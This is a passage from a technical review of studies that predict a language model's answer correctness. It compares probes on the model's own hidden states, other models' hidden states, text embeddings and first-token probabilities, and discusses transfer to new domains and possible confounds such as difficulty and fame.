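Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues changed the questions more drastically. They trained classifiers on TriviaQA and tested them, without retraining, on five other sets of questions. These sets ask for the country a city such as Hungerford is in, a notable person's birth year, the country that won an Olympic event, the result of a simple calculation, and the answer to a GSM8K word problem. The hidden-state classifier is the difference-of-means direction described at the start, at a layer chosen using only TriviaQA. The main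 comparison is a logistic regression on OpenAI's text embeddings. Each cell below gives the text classifier's AUROC, then the direction's.

| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 / 0.804 | 0.630 / 0.722 | 0.663 / 0.732 | 0.623 / 0.680 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 / 0.826 | 0.583 / 0.708 | 0.672 / 0.880 | 0.568 / 0.770 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 / 0.758 | 0.723 / 0.800 | 0.708 / 0.842 | 0.622 / 0.586 |
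| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 / 0.735 | 0.709 / 0.825 | 0.663 / 0.879 | 0.601 / 0.638 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 / 0.796 | 0.673 / 0.760 | 0.710 / 0.880 | 0.638 / 0.645 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 / 0.734 | 0.623 / 0.680 | 0.682 / 0.840 | 0.626 / 0.670 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier scores about 0.05 higher than the direction for five of the six models. On cities and birth years, the direction scores higher for all six models. Its lead on cities ranges from 0.07 to 0.22, while its scores there vary by only about 0.01 to 0.02 across the five data folds.

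On Olympic medals, the direction has a large lead for Llama 3.3 70B and almost none for Mistral, and it does worse than the text classifier for Qwen. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues nevertheless describe it as the strongest method on this dataset, with a margin of 4 to 15 points. In the text, they also claim an improvement of 10 to 22 points on birth years, but it is about 6 to 12 points by the scores in their table.

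Neither method worked well on GSM8K. The TriviaQA direction scored between 0.50 and 0.60, and the text classifier between 0.56 and 0.60. The hidden states do contain some information about success on these problems that the TriviaQA direction misses, since a direction trained on GSM8K itself was 65% to 67% accurate, where guessing would apparently give 50%.

The main table also leaves out the best text classifier on TriviaQA, gradient-boosted decision trees trained on the same embeddings, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report in an appendix. The trees scored 0.83 to 0.90 and beat the direction by 0.03 to 0.11 for all six models, so the text was enough to outperform this probe on familiar trivia.

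That doesn't show that the embeddings contain more usable information than the hidden states, because the classifiers are unequal. The direction in the hidden states is a difference of means, which ignores how the numbers in the vectors vary together and does as well with a small part of the training set as with all of it. Logistic regression, used on the embeddings, adjusts its weights jointly and can use many small regularities in the full set. Logistic regression on the hidden states might have beaten the embeddings on TriviaQA too.

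### Does better transfer show self-knowledge?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues argue that the text classifier relies on accidental patterns in trivia questions that don't hold for new subjects. They say the direction's better transfer "confirms" a signal of the model's own competence that the question's meaning alone does not contain. There are at least two other explanations for the better transfer.

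The direction may transfer better because it is a simpler classifier. The two text classifiers use identical embeddings, so any difference between their results comes from the choice of classifier. For all six models, decision trees do better than logistic regression on TriviaQA but worse on cities, birth years and medals. With Mistral, for example, the trees score 0.898 on TriviaQA against 0.846 for logistic regression, and 0.558 on birth years against 0.673. A difference of means is simpler than either, and part of its advantage over logistic regression may also come from the choice of classifier. Computing a difference of means on the OpenAI embeddings would show how much.

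The direction may also reflect how difficult or familiar a question is in general, which would carry over between subjects. The paper's examples fit this. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and those about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith scored lowest. Anyone could guess that a language model is more likely to know the first two birth years. For questions about cities, population would be an obvious baseline and might account for much of the direction's score.

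The arithmetic results support the same conclusion. When both were trained only on trivia, the direction scored 0.78 to 0.86 on calculations, while the text classifier scored 0.34 to 0.53. The text classifier failed because it had learned nothing about calculations from trivia, and for some models its ranking was backwards. Yet the text does show how difficult a calculation is. Adding 5 and 2 is easier than multiplying 531 by 955, and a rule based on the operation and the number of digits would probably predict most of the errors. The direction generalizes well, but it may simply be detecting difficulty.

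*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues more broadly that studies predicting the outcome of a model's reasoning from its hidden states rarely control for problem difficulty, although other research has shown that difficulty can be read directly from hidden states.

A text-only predictor can also transfer better than probes. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write conclusions from logical premises, then tested predictors on types of proof that were not in the training data. Before the model had written anything, a baseline with four features, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, beat every hidden-state probe. The paper's main text doesn't give the scores for this comparison, so the size of the difference is unclear. Still, the result shows that simple measures of difficulty can transfer well,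 so better transfer doesn't prove self-knowledge.

The hidden-state method can also learn cues specific to a dataset. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate direction on each of the smaller datasets, most directions were nearly at right angles to one another. The exceptions were those for cities and birth years. They conclude that some directions reflect features of the dataset instead of correctness, and suggest that the direction trained on TriviaQA transfers best because that dataset's questions are so varied. The choice of training questions therefore matters, as well as the choice between text and hidden states.

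Better transfer is useful to an operator whatever causes it, because real users' questions won't match the training set. Only the ranking transfers reliably, though. Ministral's direction had an AUROC of 0.840 on city questions, but with the cutoff learned from TriviaQA its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. A direction and cutoff learned from city questions were 77% accurate. An operator who moves a probe to a new subject will therefore probably need some graded questions from that subject to set the cutoff.

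### A cue that misleads the model

Cues in the questions can help a classifier predict errors, but they can also cause errors and make them harder to detect. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created profiles of 20,000 fictional people, with attributes such as birth city and employer. They controlled how often a person's surname determined an attribute, then trained small language models on the profiles. As the link between surname and attribute became stronger, linear probes and confidence measures both became worse at detecting the models' wrong answers. The same happened when they trained an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters on such profiles.

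A likely reason is that the model learns to answer from the surname. When it is asked about an unfamiliar person with a familiar surname, it confidently gives the usual birth city for that surname, and its hidden state may look much like it does when the model has stored the fact. Some of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested need the written answer, so the results may not fully apply to probes at the end of a prompt. They do suggest that a hidden state can show whether the model has an answer ready without showing whether that answer is true.

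### Holding the question fixed

Removing cues one at a time can't rule out cues that nobody has noticed. Seo and colleagues found that the question still predicted the grades somewhat better than chance after every change. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question is a more complete control, because no feature of the question can distinguish the two answers.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares features of the question with hidden states from after the model has begun to write. On a set of questions designed to test the effect of difficulty, the two predicted correctness about equally well. But the hidden states also helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which the question's features could not do.

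A probe at the end of the prompt can't pass this test, because two sampled answers to the same prompt start from the same hidden state and so get the same score. To test such a probe with the question held fixed, researchers have to vary the model rather than the answer.

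## Tests that read a different model's hidden states

Llama and Gemma can process the same trivia question, but they have stored different sets of facts. A probe on Gemma's hidden state can use information about the question to predict whether Llama will answer correctly, but it can't use information about which facts Llama has stored. If a probe on Llama's own hidden state predicts better, the extra accuracy probably comes from information about Llama. This control is stricter than using a text-embedding model, especially one as small as Seo and colleagues used, because Gemma is about as large as Llama and should represent questions about as well.

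Ashuach and colleagues ran this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model was the target in turn, and its hidden states were compared with those of the other two. The questions came from three factual datasets (4,000 from Mintaka and 10,000 each from TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (10,000 from MATH and about 1,000 from GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems). The models answered the HotpotQA questions without the supporting documents that come with that dataset.

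Ashuach and colleagues saved the state at the question's last token from every fifth layer, and trained a logistic regression on it to predict the target's grades. A *self-probe* uses the target's own state, and a *cross-model probe* uses another model's. Their main measure, the *premium gap*, is the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best cross-model probe.

On the full test sets, self-probes did not reliably beat cross-model probes. Gemma's own states predicted its factual answers about 0.02 better than any other model's states did, but Llama's and Qwen's own states gave no advantage. Gemma's lead is also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because its states predicted every model well. They were the best source in seven of the nine combinations of target model and factual dataset with linear probes, and in all nine with small neural networks, though these counts presumably include the three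 combinations in which Gemma is the target. In mathematics, cross-model probes and probes on an 8-billion-parameter embedding model did as well as self-probes for all three targets.

An operator who can't see inside a closed model could run an open model on the same prompts and train a probe on its hidden states to predict the closed model's behavior, probably with little loss of accuracy. The closed model's hidden states may still contain information specific to that model.

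### How agreement between models hides a difference

The three models mostly got the same questions right and wrong. On average, two models got the same grade on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. So if Gemma's hidden state contains a signal of whether Gemma will succeed, a probe can use that signal to predict Llama's success most of the time.

Suppose Gemma and Llama each answer half of the questions correctly and get the same grade on 80% of them. A predictor given only Gemma's grades would be right about Llama 80% of the time, and its AUROC would be 0.80, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of science and history questions. The actual self-probes on the factual datasets scored roughly 0.71 to 0.80. Information about Gemma can therefore make up for having no information about Llama.

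Ashuach and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why Gemma's hidden states work well for predicting other models' behavior. Gemma's states may represent questions better. Or they may combine a good representation of the question with a signal about Gemma's own success, and together these may be more useful for predicting Llama's behavior than whatever Llama's own state contains about Llama.

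### Questions on which the models disagree

To separate the two explanations, Ashuach and colleagues scored the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't, which they call the *disagreement subset*. Each pair of models has its own subset, and on TriviaQA these range from 1,588 to 2,320 questions. Gemma's success no longer indicates Llama's on these questions, since Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right.

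The researchers trained the probes on the full training sets and used the disagreement subset only for testing. If they had retrained on that subset, a probe on Gemma's state could have learned to detect that Gemma would succeed and predict failure for Llama, which would be correct every time Gemma did succeed. The probe's score would then measure what Gemma's state contains about Gemma rather than about Llama.

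With this change, the self-probes had a small lead on factual questions. The lead was statistically significant in all nine combinations of target and dataset, with both linear probes and small neural networks. Ashuach and colleagues then added Qwen3 32B, both as a target and as a source for the others. A larger model should represent questions better, so probes that read its hidden states should be harder to beat. The table shows the self-probe's lead in AUROC over the best cross-model probe with Qwen3 32B included, averaged over layers.

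| Target | Mintaka: all | Mintaka: disagreement | TriviaQA: all | TriviaQA: disagreement | HotpotQA: all | HotpotQA: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.012 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | 0.016 | −0.010 | 0.015 | −0.007 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.010 | 0.022 | −0.006 | 0.015 |

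On the disagreement subsets, eleven of the twelve comparisons show leads of 0.015 to 0.034, and nine of these leads are significant. Only Qwen3 32B on Mintaka shows no lead. A second set of results gives larger leads, up to 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA. The caption describes these as averages over all layers too, but the accompanying text mentions both layer-averaged and best-layer results, so they are probably the scores at each probe's best layer. If so, averaging over weak early layers cuts the lead by about half.

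Even the larger figure is modest, and the scores behind it are low. Ashuach and colleagues also report each lead as a share of the distance between the cross-model probe's score and a perfect 1, so dividing the lead by this share gives the distance. For Gemma on the full TriviaQA set, the lead of 0.018 is 6.7% of the distance, so the distance is about 0.27. The cross-model probe therefore scored about 0.73 and the self-probe about 0.75. On the disagreement subset, the lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance, so the distance is about 0.50. There, the cross-model probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53.

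By the same calculation, the factual self-probes scored between about 0.49 and 0.57 on the disagreement subsets when averaged over layers, and between 0.53 and 0.61 at what are probably their best layers. When Llama and Gemma disagree, a probe on Llama's own hidden state is only slightly better than chance at predicting which of them is right. Most of a self-probe's score of about 0.75 on ordinary test sets must therefore come from information that the models share.

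### When the other model's signal points the wrong way

The disagreement subset puts the cross-model probe at a disadvantage. Because Gemma and Llama usually agree, a probe trained on Gemma's state learns to treat signs of Gemma's success as evidence that Llama will succeed too. On the subset, Gemma succeeds only when Llama fails, so relying on those signs leads to wrong predictions. This may lower the cross-model probe's score, which would widen the gap even if Llama's state contained nothing about Llama.

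Suppose Gemma's state contains a weak signal about Gemma's own success, Llama's state contains no such signal about Llama, and nothing else in either state is useful on the subset. If Gemma's signal predicts Gemma's grades there with an AUROC of 0.53, it will predict Llama's with an AUROC of 0.47. The self-probe on Llama scores 0.50, and its lead of 0.03 would wrongly suggest that Llama's state contains a signal about Llama's own success.

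With Gemma as the target, the self-probe scores 0.53 and the probe on Llama's state scores 0.50, so the lead is 0.03 again. Only Gemma's state contains a signal about its own model, but the equal leads make it look as if both states do. If both contained a signal of this strength, the scores would be 0.53 and 0.47, and the lead would be 0.06, twice what either signal contributes.

Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that the network may represent questions near the boundary of a model's ability differently, in a way that favors self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the cross-model probes lost more. This is a reasonable answer to an objection about difficulty, but the misleading signal would also make cross-model probes lose more.

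The gap is still informative, because the misleading signal can exist only if some model's state contains information about that model. If the states contained only equally good information about the question, both probes would rank the questions the same way and there would be no gap. A better representation of the question can't easily explain the results either, since it should favor the same model's states on both test sets. But the best cross-model probe beat Llama's self-probe by 0.012 on the full HotpotQA set and trailed it by 0.020 on the disagreement subset.

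The results also suggest that more than one model has a signal about itself. Ashuach and colleagues report that self-probes beat cross-model probes for every pair of the three smaller models on every factual dataset. In the simplified example, a pair shows a gap only if at least one of its members has such a signal. If only Gemma had one, Llama and Qwen would show no gap, so at least two of the three models must have one. The gap can't measure the size of any one model's self-knowledge, and the figures in the table are best read as upper estimates of it.

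Using a different source model would avoid the problem. When Llama and Gemma disagree on a question, Qwen sometimes agrees with one and sometimes with the other, so a signal about Qwen's own success shouldn't systematically skew a probe's predictions about Llama. The embedding model would also work, since it doesn't answer questions and so has no success of its own to represent. Another option is conditional probing with Gemma's state as the baseline, which wouldn't require selecting questions by their grades.

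### No lead in mathematics

Even on the MATH questions where the models disagreed, the self-probes scored 0.004 to 0.011 below the best cross-model probe, averaged over layers. The disagreement subsets for the three smaller models each had 2,519 to 2,967 questions, so a lead as large as Gemma's on TriviaQA should have been visible.

Selecting questions on which the models disagree produced no gap in mathematics, so that selection alone is less likely to explain the gap on factual questions. If anything, the result suggests that neither model's hidden state contained much information about that model's own success in mathematics. The MATH comparison therefore does not support Lugoloobi and colleagues' view that hidden states encode difficulty specific to the model.

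On MATH, working back to absolute scores gives about 0.38 for Llama's self-probe on its disagreement subset and about 0.66 for Gemma's. The best cross-model probe scored close to the self-probe in each case. The probes were therefore picking up something about these problems, though for Llama it was mostly misleading. It was probably information about the question, since the hidden states of different models gave almost the same score. So 0.50 is not a neutral baseline on these subsets, and the cross-model probe's distance from it doesn't measure how much a misleading signal lowered its score.

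GSM1K provides much weaker evidence. The best cross-model probes outscored the self-probes of the three smaller models by 0.090 to 0.145 in the results that are probably for the best layer. But the disagreement subsets contain only 142 to 216 questions, and with 142, an AUROC near 0.60 has a margin of error of at least ±0.09. The cross-model score is also the best of several models, so it is more likely to be high by chance. The self-probes trailed in most layers, so chance may not explain the whole gap, but its measured size is unreliable.

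Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can represent. But the length of the answers could also explain their results. The models could write up to 32 tokens to answer a factual question and up to 2,048 to work through a mathematical one. A model may already have retrieved a factual answer before it starts writing, whereas the success of a long solution depends largely on what the model has yet to write. Researchers could separate the effect of subject from that of length by having the models answer mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning, and repeating the comparison.

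### Where the factual lead appears

If the self-probe's lead on factual questions comes from retrieval, it should be absent before the network has retrieved anything. The layer-by-layer scores fit this. In the early layers of all three models, the lead on disagreement subsets was about zero or slightly negative. It became reliably positive starting around layers 10 to 15, a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and kept growing. On MATH, it stayed near zero at every layer.

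Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of a probe's score comes from recognizing the things a question mentions. They put the named entities and nouns from each question into the template "This text discusses [A], [B], and [C]." The target model processed this sentence instead of the question, and the probe used the resulting hidden state to predict the grade on the original question.

They measured the share of the original probe's advantage over guessing that the new probe kept. If guessing scored 0.50, the original probe 0.80 and the new one 0.725, the advantage would fall from 0.30 to 0.225, and 75% of it would remain. The new probe kept 53.7% of the advantage on Mintaka, 75.0% on TriviaQA and 73.5% on HotpotQA. On all three trivia datasets, then, a probe could keep more than half of the advantage without information about what the question asks about the people and places in it.

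The share was 75.6% on MATH, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" and "asymptote" indicate the topic. The probe's score fell to about 0.49 on GSM1K, where words such as "savings account" don't show how many steps a problem takes.

This test used all the questions, so it explains most of the score but not the self-probe's small lead. It also doesn't separate general fame from familiarity to one model. To separate them, the researchers would have to give the names alone to several models and compare the models' hidden states on the disagreement subsets.

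### Predictors that see the answer

Before this study, most evidence against self-knowledge came from predictors that also saw the target's answer. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models on about 20,000 graded questions and answers to estimate whether an answer is correct. They tested the models on MMLU, a 57-subject exam. Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. When the exam was open-ended, probes on frozen hidden states did no better than classifiers trained on sentence embeddings from sBERT or OpenAI. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that what these predictors learn is probably not specific to one model.

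When a model can see the answer, however, its task is partly to check it. A model that knows more will notice more mistakes, including those of other models, and this can outweigh any advantage a model has in predicting itself. Kapoor and colleagues separated the two abilities by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones and keeping the original grades. A model trained this way can learn only how questions relate to grades. It did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. Much of what the frozen probe used may therefore have come from the question alone, even though the probe had access to the answer.

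The experiments behind *Generalized Correctness Models* include both versions of the task. The researchers fine-tuned language models on MMLU questions and the grades of a target model, in one version with the target's full answer and in the other without it. They had each model predict itself and at least one other model, and tested on about 3,500 questions. These are the AUROCs:

| Target | Rival predictor | Answer hidden: self | Answer hidden: rival | Answer shown: self | Answer shown: rival |
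|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.791 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.775 | 0.804 |

The study finds no consistent advantage for self-prediction, and the individual rows show none either. But each row mixes self-knowledge with the predictor's general ability. Averaging the two rows of a pair removes the effect of general ability, since each model then appears once predicting itself and once predicting the other. With the answer hidden, self-prediction is ahead by an average of 0.013 for the large pair and 0.009 for the small one. With the answer shown, it is behind by 0.017 and 0.014. One plausible reason is that a model tends to judge its own wrong answers correct because it has just produced them.

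The small lead with the answer hidden could easily be noise. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B twice to predict itself with the answer hidden, and the two runs scored 0.719 and 0.730, a difference as large as the lead. But a lead of 0.01 would also be compatible with Ashuach and colleagues' results, because these scores come from full test sets, on which the models presumably agree most of the time. The study shows that any self-knowledge adds very little to an ordinary prediction of correctness, but it can't rule out the small amount that appears when models disagree.

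The study is named after a Qwen3 8B model fine-tuned on the grades of eight models. When shown the answer, it predicted Llama 3.1 8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a "specific" model trained on Llama's grades alone. With the answer hidden, the scores were 0.781 and 0.735. The comparison doesn't test self-knowledge, because both predictors are Qwen3 8B models without access to Llama's internals.

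It does show how much a predictor can gain from more grades. Llama is likely to miss questions that seven other models miss, and the general model was trained on eight times as many grades. Its score of 0.781 is also well above the 0.728 that Llama reached when fine-tuned to predict itself, although Qwen3 8B may just be the better predictor. An operator who can't access a model's hidden states might therefore do better to collect grades from several models.

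Two studies of behavior other than correctness had opposite results on whether a model is a better source of information about its own behavior than another model is. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. Each model was trained on data about itself and on data about the other, and a model trained on the other's behavior predicted it as well as the other model could. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behavior on other inputs more than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer, even a stronger one. Both tests depend on what models write or learn in training, so neither shows what a frozen hidden state contains at the end of a prompt.

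### Recall without truth

A self-probe could beat a cross-model probe on factual questions by detecting that the target has retrieved something, whether or not the retrieved information is correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that hidden states mostly reflect this kind of recall. In the paper's example, a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago uses that association when it generates the correct answer that he studied there and also when it generates the wrong answer that he was born there.

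They gave 12,293 prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as *associated*, meaning that it relied on something the model had learned about the subject. They classed the other errors as *unassociated*. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

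The researchers then trained classifiers to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time, using equal numbers of each. One predictor in the table, the average monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, requires no access to the model.

| Predictor | Llama: associated errors | Llama: unassociated errors | Mistral: associated errors | Mistral: unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
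| Probe on the last token's state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probe detects unassociated errors well, but a subject's page views predict them almost as well. In roughly the least popular third of subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34% in the most popular group. Any large model's hidden state is likely to reflect how famous a subject is, which helps explain why a probe on Gemma's state can predict Llama's factual errors so well.

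On associated errors, page views are no better than guessing, while the probe still reaches 0.69 for Llama. The probe's advantage could come from information about the model or from the type of question. If Llama often gives a person's best-known city when asked for a birthplace, a probe could learn to predict errors on birthplace questions. Predicting Llama's errors from Gemma's hidden states would help decide between these explanations, but Cheang and colleagues didn't include another model's states among their predictors.

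Their results suggest a limit to the self-knowledge in Ashuach and colleagues' factual tests. When Llama has an association with a subject and Gemma has none, Llama's state may show it, and Llama is more likely than Gemma to answer correctly. This would give the self-probe a lead on the disagreement subset but not on mathematics problems, where there is usually no single fact to recall. But if both models associate Obama with Chicago and only one wrongly gives it as his birthplace, both states would contain a signal of recall, and that signal wouldn't show which model is right.

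## Probes against first-token probabilities

In Cheang and colleagues' tests, the probe predicted errors better than the probability of the answer's first token did, by 0.03 to 0.20 AUROC. Their prompts stop where the answer begins, so the next token is the start of the answer. After an ordinary question, the next token may only be a word such as "The".

An ideal probe on the final hidden state could never do worse than the next-token probabilities, but actual probes have done worse in several tests, mostly on unfamiliar subjects. A probe can be better than the probability in three ways, and each needs its own evidence. It may rank prompts more accurately. It may be better calibrated, so that the predicted behavior occurs on about 70% of the prompts it gives a 70% chance. Or it may improve the ranking when a classifier combines it with the probability. Most of the published evidence concerns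 ranking.

### From a distribution to a score

Suppose a model has to say which river flows through Baghdad. With no instructions about form, it gives "The" a probability of 0.90, "Tigris" 0.06, "Baghdad" 0.03 and "It" 0.01. Told to answer in one word, it gives "Tigris" 0.48, "Euphrates" 0.42, "Nile" 0.06 and "Jordan" 0.04. These are three common ways to turn such a distribution into a score:

| Measure | Free answer | One-word answer |
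|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Gap between the top two | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Entropy | 0.60 bits | 1.46 bits |

All three measures make the free answer look safe because the model is nearly certain to begin with "The". But it chooses between the two rivers at the second token, which none of these measures covers. Conversely, if a model might begin the same correct answer with "The", "Tigris" or "It", each with a probability of about 0.3, the highest probability is low even though the answer isn't in doubt. Adding up the probabilities of the top few first tokens reduces this problem.

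A fourth measure is the total probability of tokens chosen in advance, such as "Yes" rather than "No", or the usual first words of a refusal. For the Qwen model whose refusals nearly all begin with "As of", the probability of "As" would be an obvious one to try.

Researchers use different names for these measures. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses "uncertainty" for a property of the model's whole distribution of responses to a query. It notes that some researchers use "confidence" only for a property of a single response, while others use the two words interchangeably.

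### The whole distribution as input

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, asked six open models (6.7 to 40 billion parameters) trivia questions and questions about capitals, founders and birthplaces. They gave one classifier the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary instead of choosing a single measure. They gave a second classifier of the same design the activations from the fully connected part of the last layer, taken at the same position, before the first answer token.

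The classifier on activations had a higher AUROC than the one on probabilities in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, by 0.07 on average. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 to 0.72 for the one on probabilities. The activation classifier's overall advantage is clear, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 in a single combination means little, because each set had at most about 2,000 test questions and the results come from one random split.

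Both did better than guessing even though the first token was nearly always the same. Apart from the Falcon models' answers about birthplaces, 99.5% of answers began with a line break, so the useful information must be in the probabilities of the line break and of the other tokens the model might have written. Entropy captured little of this information. It was usually higher before wrong answers, but the difference was small and inconsistent.

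In theory, the full distribution is about as informative as the hidden state, so the lead of 0.07 probably reflects what a small network can learn from 8,000 or fewer examples. Most of the tens of thousands of probabilities are close to zero, and the differences among them are tiny compared with the largest probability. Log probabilities would have been a fairer input because, apart from a constant shared by all tokens, they are a linear function of the normalized final state. A classifier could therefore use them much as a probe uses the state.

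### Asking for one word

Seo and colleagues changed the prompt to make the first token more informative. Asked to explain *Breaking Dawn*, LLaMA-3 8B is likely to begin by repeating the title. When they add the instruction to answer in only one word, its leading candidate becomes "Tw", the start of "Twilight", the series to which the book belongs. On 2,152 such requests, the leading candidate was part of the subject's name 84.5% of the time with the normal prompt and 12.1% with the one-word prompt. (Their table has the two column headings the other way round, but the text and the example support this reading.)

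Their confidence score is the average probability of the top n candidates for the first token, with n between 1 and 30 chosen on the training questions. They found that adding later tokens made the score less informative. For example, if a model wrongly answers a question about Obama with "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone", "Harry" has a very low probability, but the last words of the title are almost certain given the first ones. An average over the whole answer would mostly reflect the length of the title.

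The table shows AUROCs for LLaMA-3 8B on a scale from 0 to 100. "Both" is a neural network that receives the hidden state together with the 30 highest probabilities from the one-word prompt.

| Questions | Confidence, normal prompt | Confidence, one word | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 71.03 | 69.23 | 88.76 | 88.95 |
| ParaRel, unseen domains | 59.51 | 73.12 | 70.34 | 76.09 |
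| Mintaka, original | 64.88 | 72.13 | 77.09 | 79.41 |
| Mintaka, two formats removed | 64.61 | 72.01 | 75.70 | 77.89 |
| Mintaka, two formats removed, unseen domains | 69.23 | 75.51 | 72.79 | 74.89 |
| HotpotQA, original | 74.88 | 77.70 | 80.58 | 83.39 |
| HotpotQA, comparisons removed | 68.82 | 73.81 | 73.17 | 75.51 |
| Explain, original | 49.45 | 62.90 | 84.68 | 85.42 |
| Explain, unseen domains | 50.57 | 62.28 | 68.55 | 70.04 |

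With the normal prompt, confidence scored below the probe in all nine rows. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it also scored lower in eight of nine rows, all except HotpotQA without comparison questions. On Explain, confidence was no better than guessing, as expected if the first token usually just repeats the subject's name.

One-word confidence beat the probe in the same three rows for both the smaller and larger models. Two of these rows are the short-answer tests on unseen domains. Removing question formats from Mintaka did not put confidence ahead. The third row is HotpotQA without comparison questions, where confidence leads by only 0.64 points for the smaller model and other published figures look inconsistent.

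The leads on unseen domains are 2.78 points on ParaRel and 2.72 on Mintaka. ParaRel has 13,974 test questions, so chance in the selection of questions can't easily explain its lead. Mintaka has at most 2,152, so its lead is less certain, although there is also a lead of 1.43 points with the larger model. On ParaRel, the lead with the larger model is 5.85 points.

These results don't show that a first-token probability predicts behavior better than a hidden state, because the two predictors apparently used different prompts. Seo and colleagues don't report a separate score for a probe trained on the hidden state from the one-word prompt, and such a probe might still have outperformed the probability.

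### Why one number can beat thousands

The probe is a network with three layers of weights. For LLaMA-3 8B, whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the first layer alone has about 400,000 weights. Training fits these weights to the domains of the training questions. For the confidence score, the researchers fit only n and a cutoff, and the cutoff doesn't affect the AUROC. The language model learned its probabilities from text on many subjects, so a change of subject is much less likely to make the confidence score unreliable.

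A probe can contain the same confidence signal as the first-token probability and still do worse on new domains. Suppose that signal alone has an AUROC of 0.73 there, and a probe adds to it a second signal of equal spread, which indicated in training whether the domain was easy but is random on new domains. If both signals are normally distributed, the probe's AUROC drops to 0.67, because the random signal often reverses the order that confidence alone would have given. On the original domains, the second signal puts the probe ahead. On ParaRel, the question alone predicted LLaMA's grades with an AUROC of 0.8261, and a single probability can hold little information about which domain a question comes from.

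Seo and colleagues explain the result by comparing a language model to a search engine. The model scores each possible next token by how well the token's vector matches the final hidden state, much as a search engine scores documents against a query. If the database has many documents on Newton and few on Lincoln, a search for Lincoln returns few good matches. They argue that the model behaves more like a search engine when the answer is one word, with less of the probability depending on grammar.

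The comparison leaves out the last step, in which softmax turns match scores into probabilities. If every token's score fell by the same amount, the probabilities wouldn't change, so a high probability means only that one token matched much better than the others. A model may give a high probability to a wrong answer just because the other tokens scored much lower.

Using only one number doesn't ensure that a predictor will hold up on new domains either. Confidence with the normal prompt is also a single number, but its score fell from 71.03 to 59.51 on ParaRel's unseen domains, while the score for one-word confidence rose from 69.23 to 73.12. Training can't explain much of either change, because so little is fitted. The new questions evidently made the normal first token less informative and the one-word token slightly more informative.

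### What the two add together

Adding the one-word probabilities to the hidden state barely raised the score on the original ParaRel questions, from 88.76 to 88.95. On the unseen domains, the combination scored 76.09, 5.75 points above the probe and 2.97 above one-word confidence. Each input apparently contributed information there that the other lacked, or that the network couldn't learn to extract from the other.

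Across both model sizes, the combination beat the better of its two parts in 15 of 18 tests. For the larger model on ParaRel's original questions, it fell short by a negligible 0.06 points. The other two exceptions were on unseen domains, where combining matters most. For LLaMA-3 8B on Mintaka, the combination scored 74.89, below the 75.51 of one-word confidence alone. For the 70-billion-parameter model on ParaRel, it scored 70.84, well below the better part's 74.51. The network had learned how much weight to give the hidden state on familiar domains, where the hidden state was more useful.

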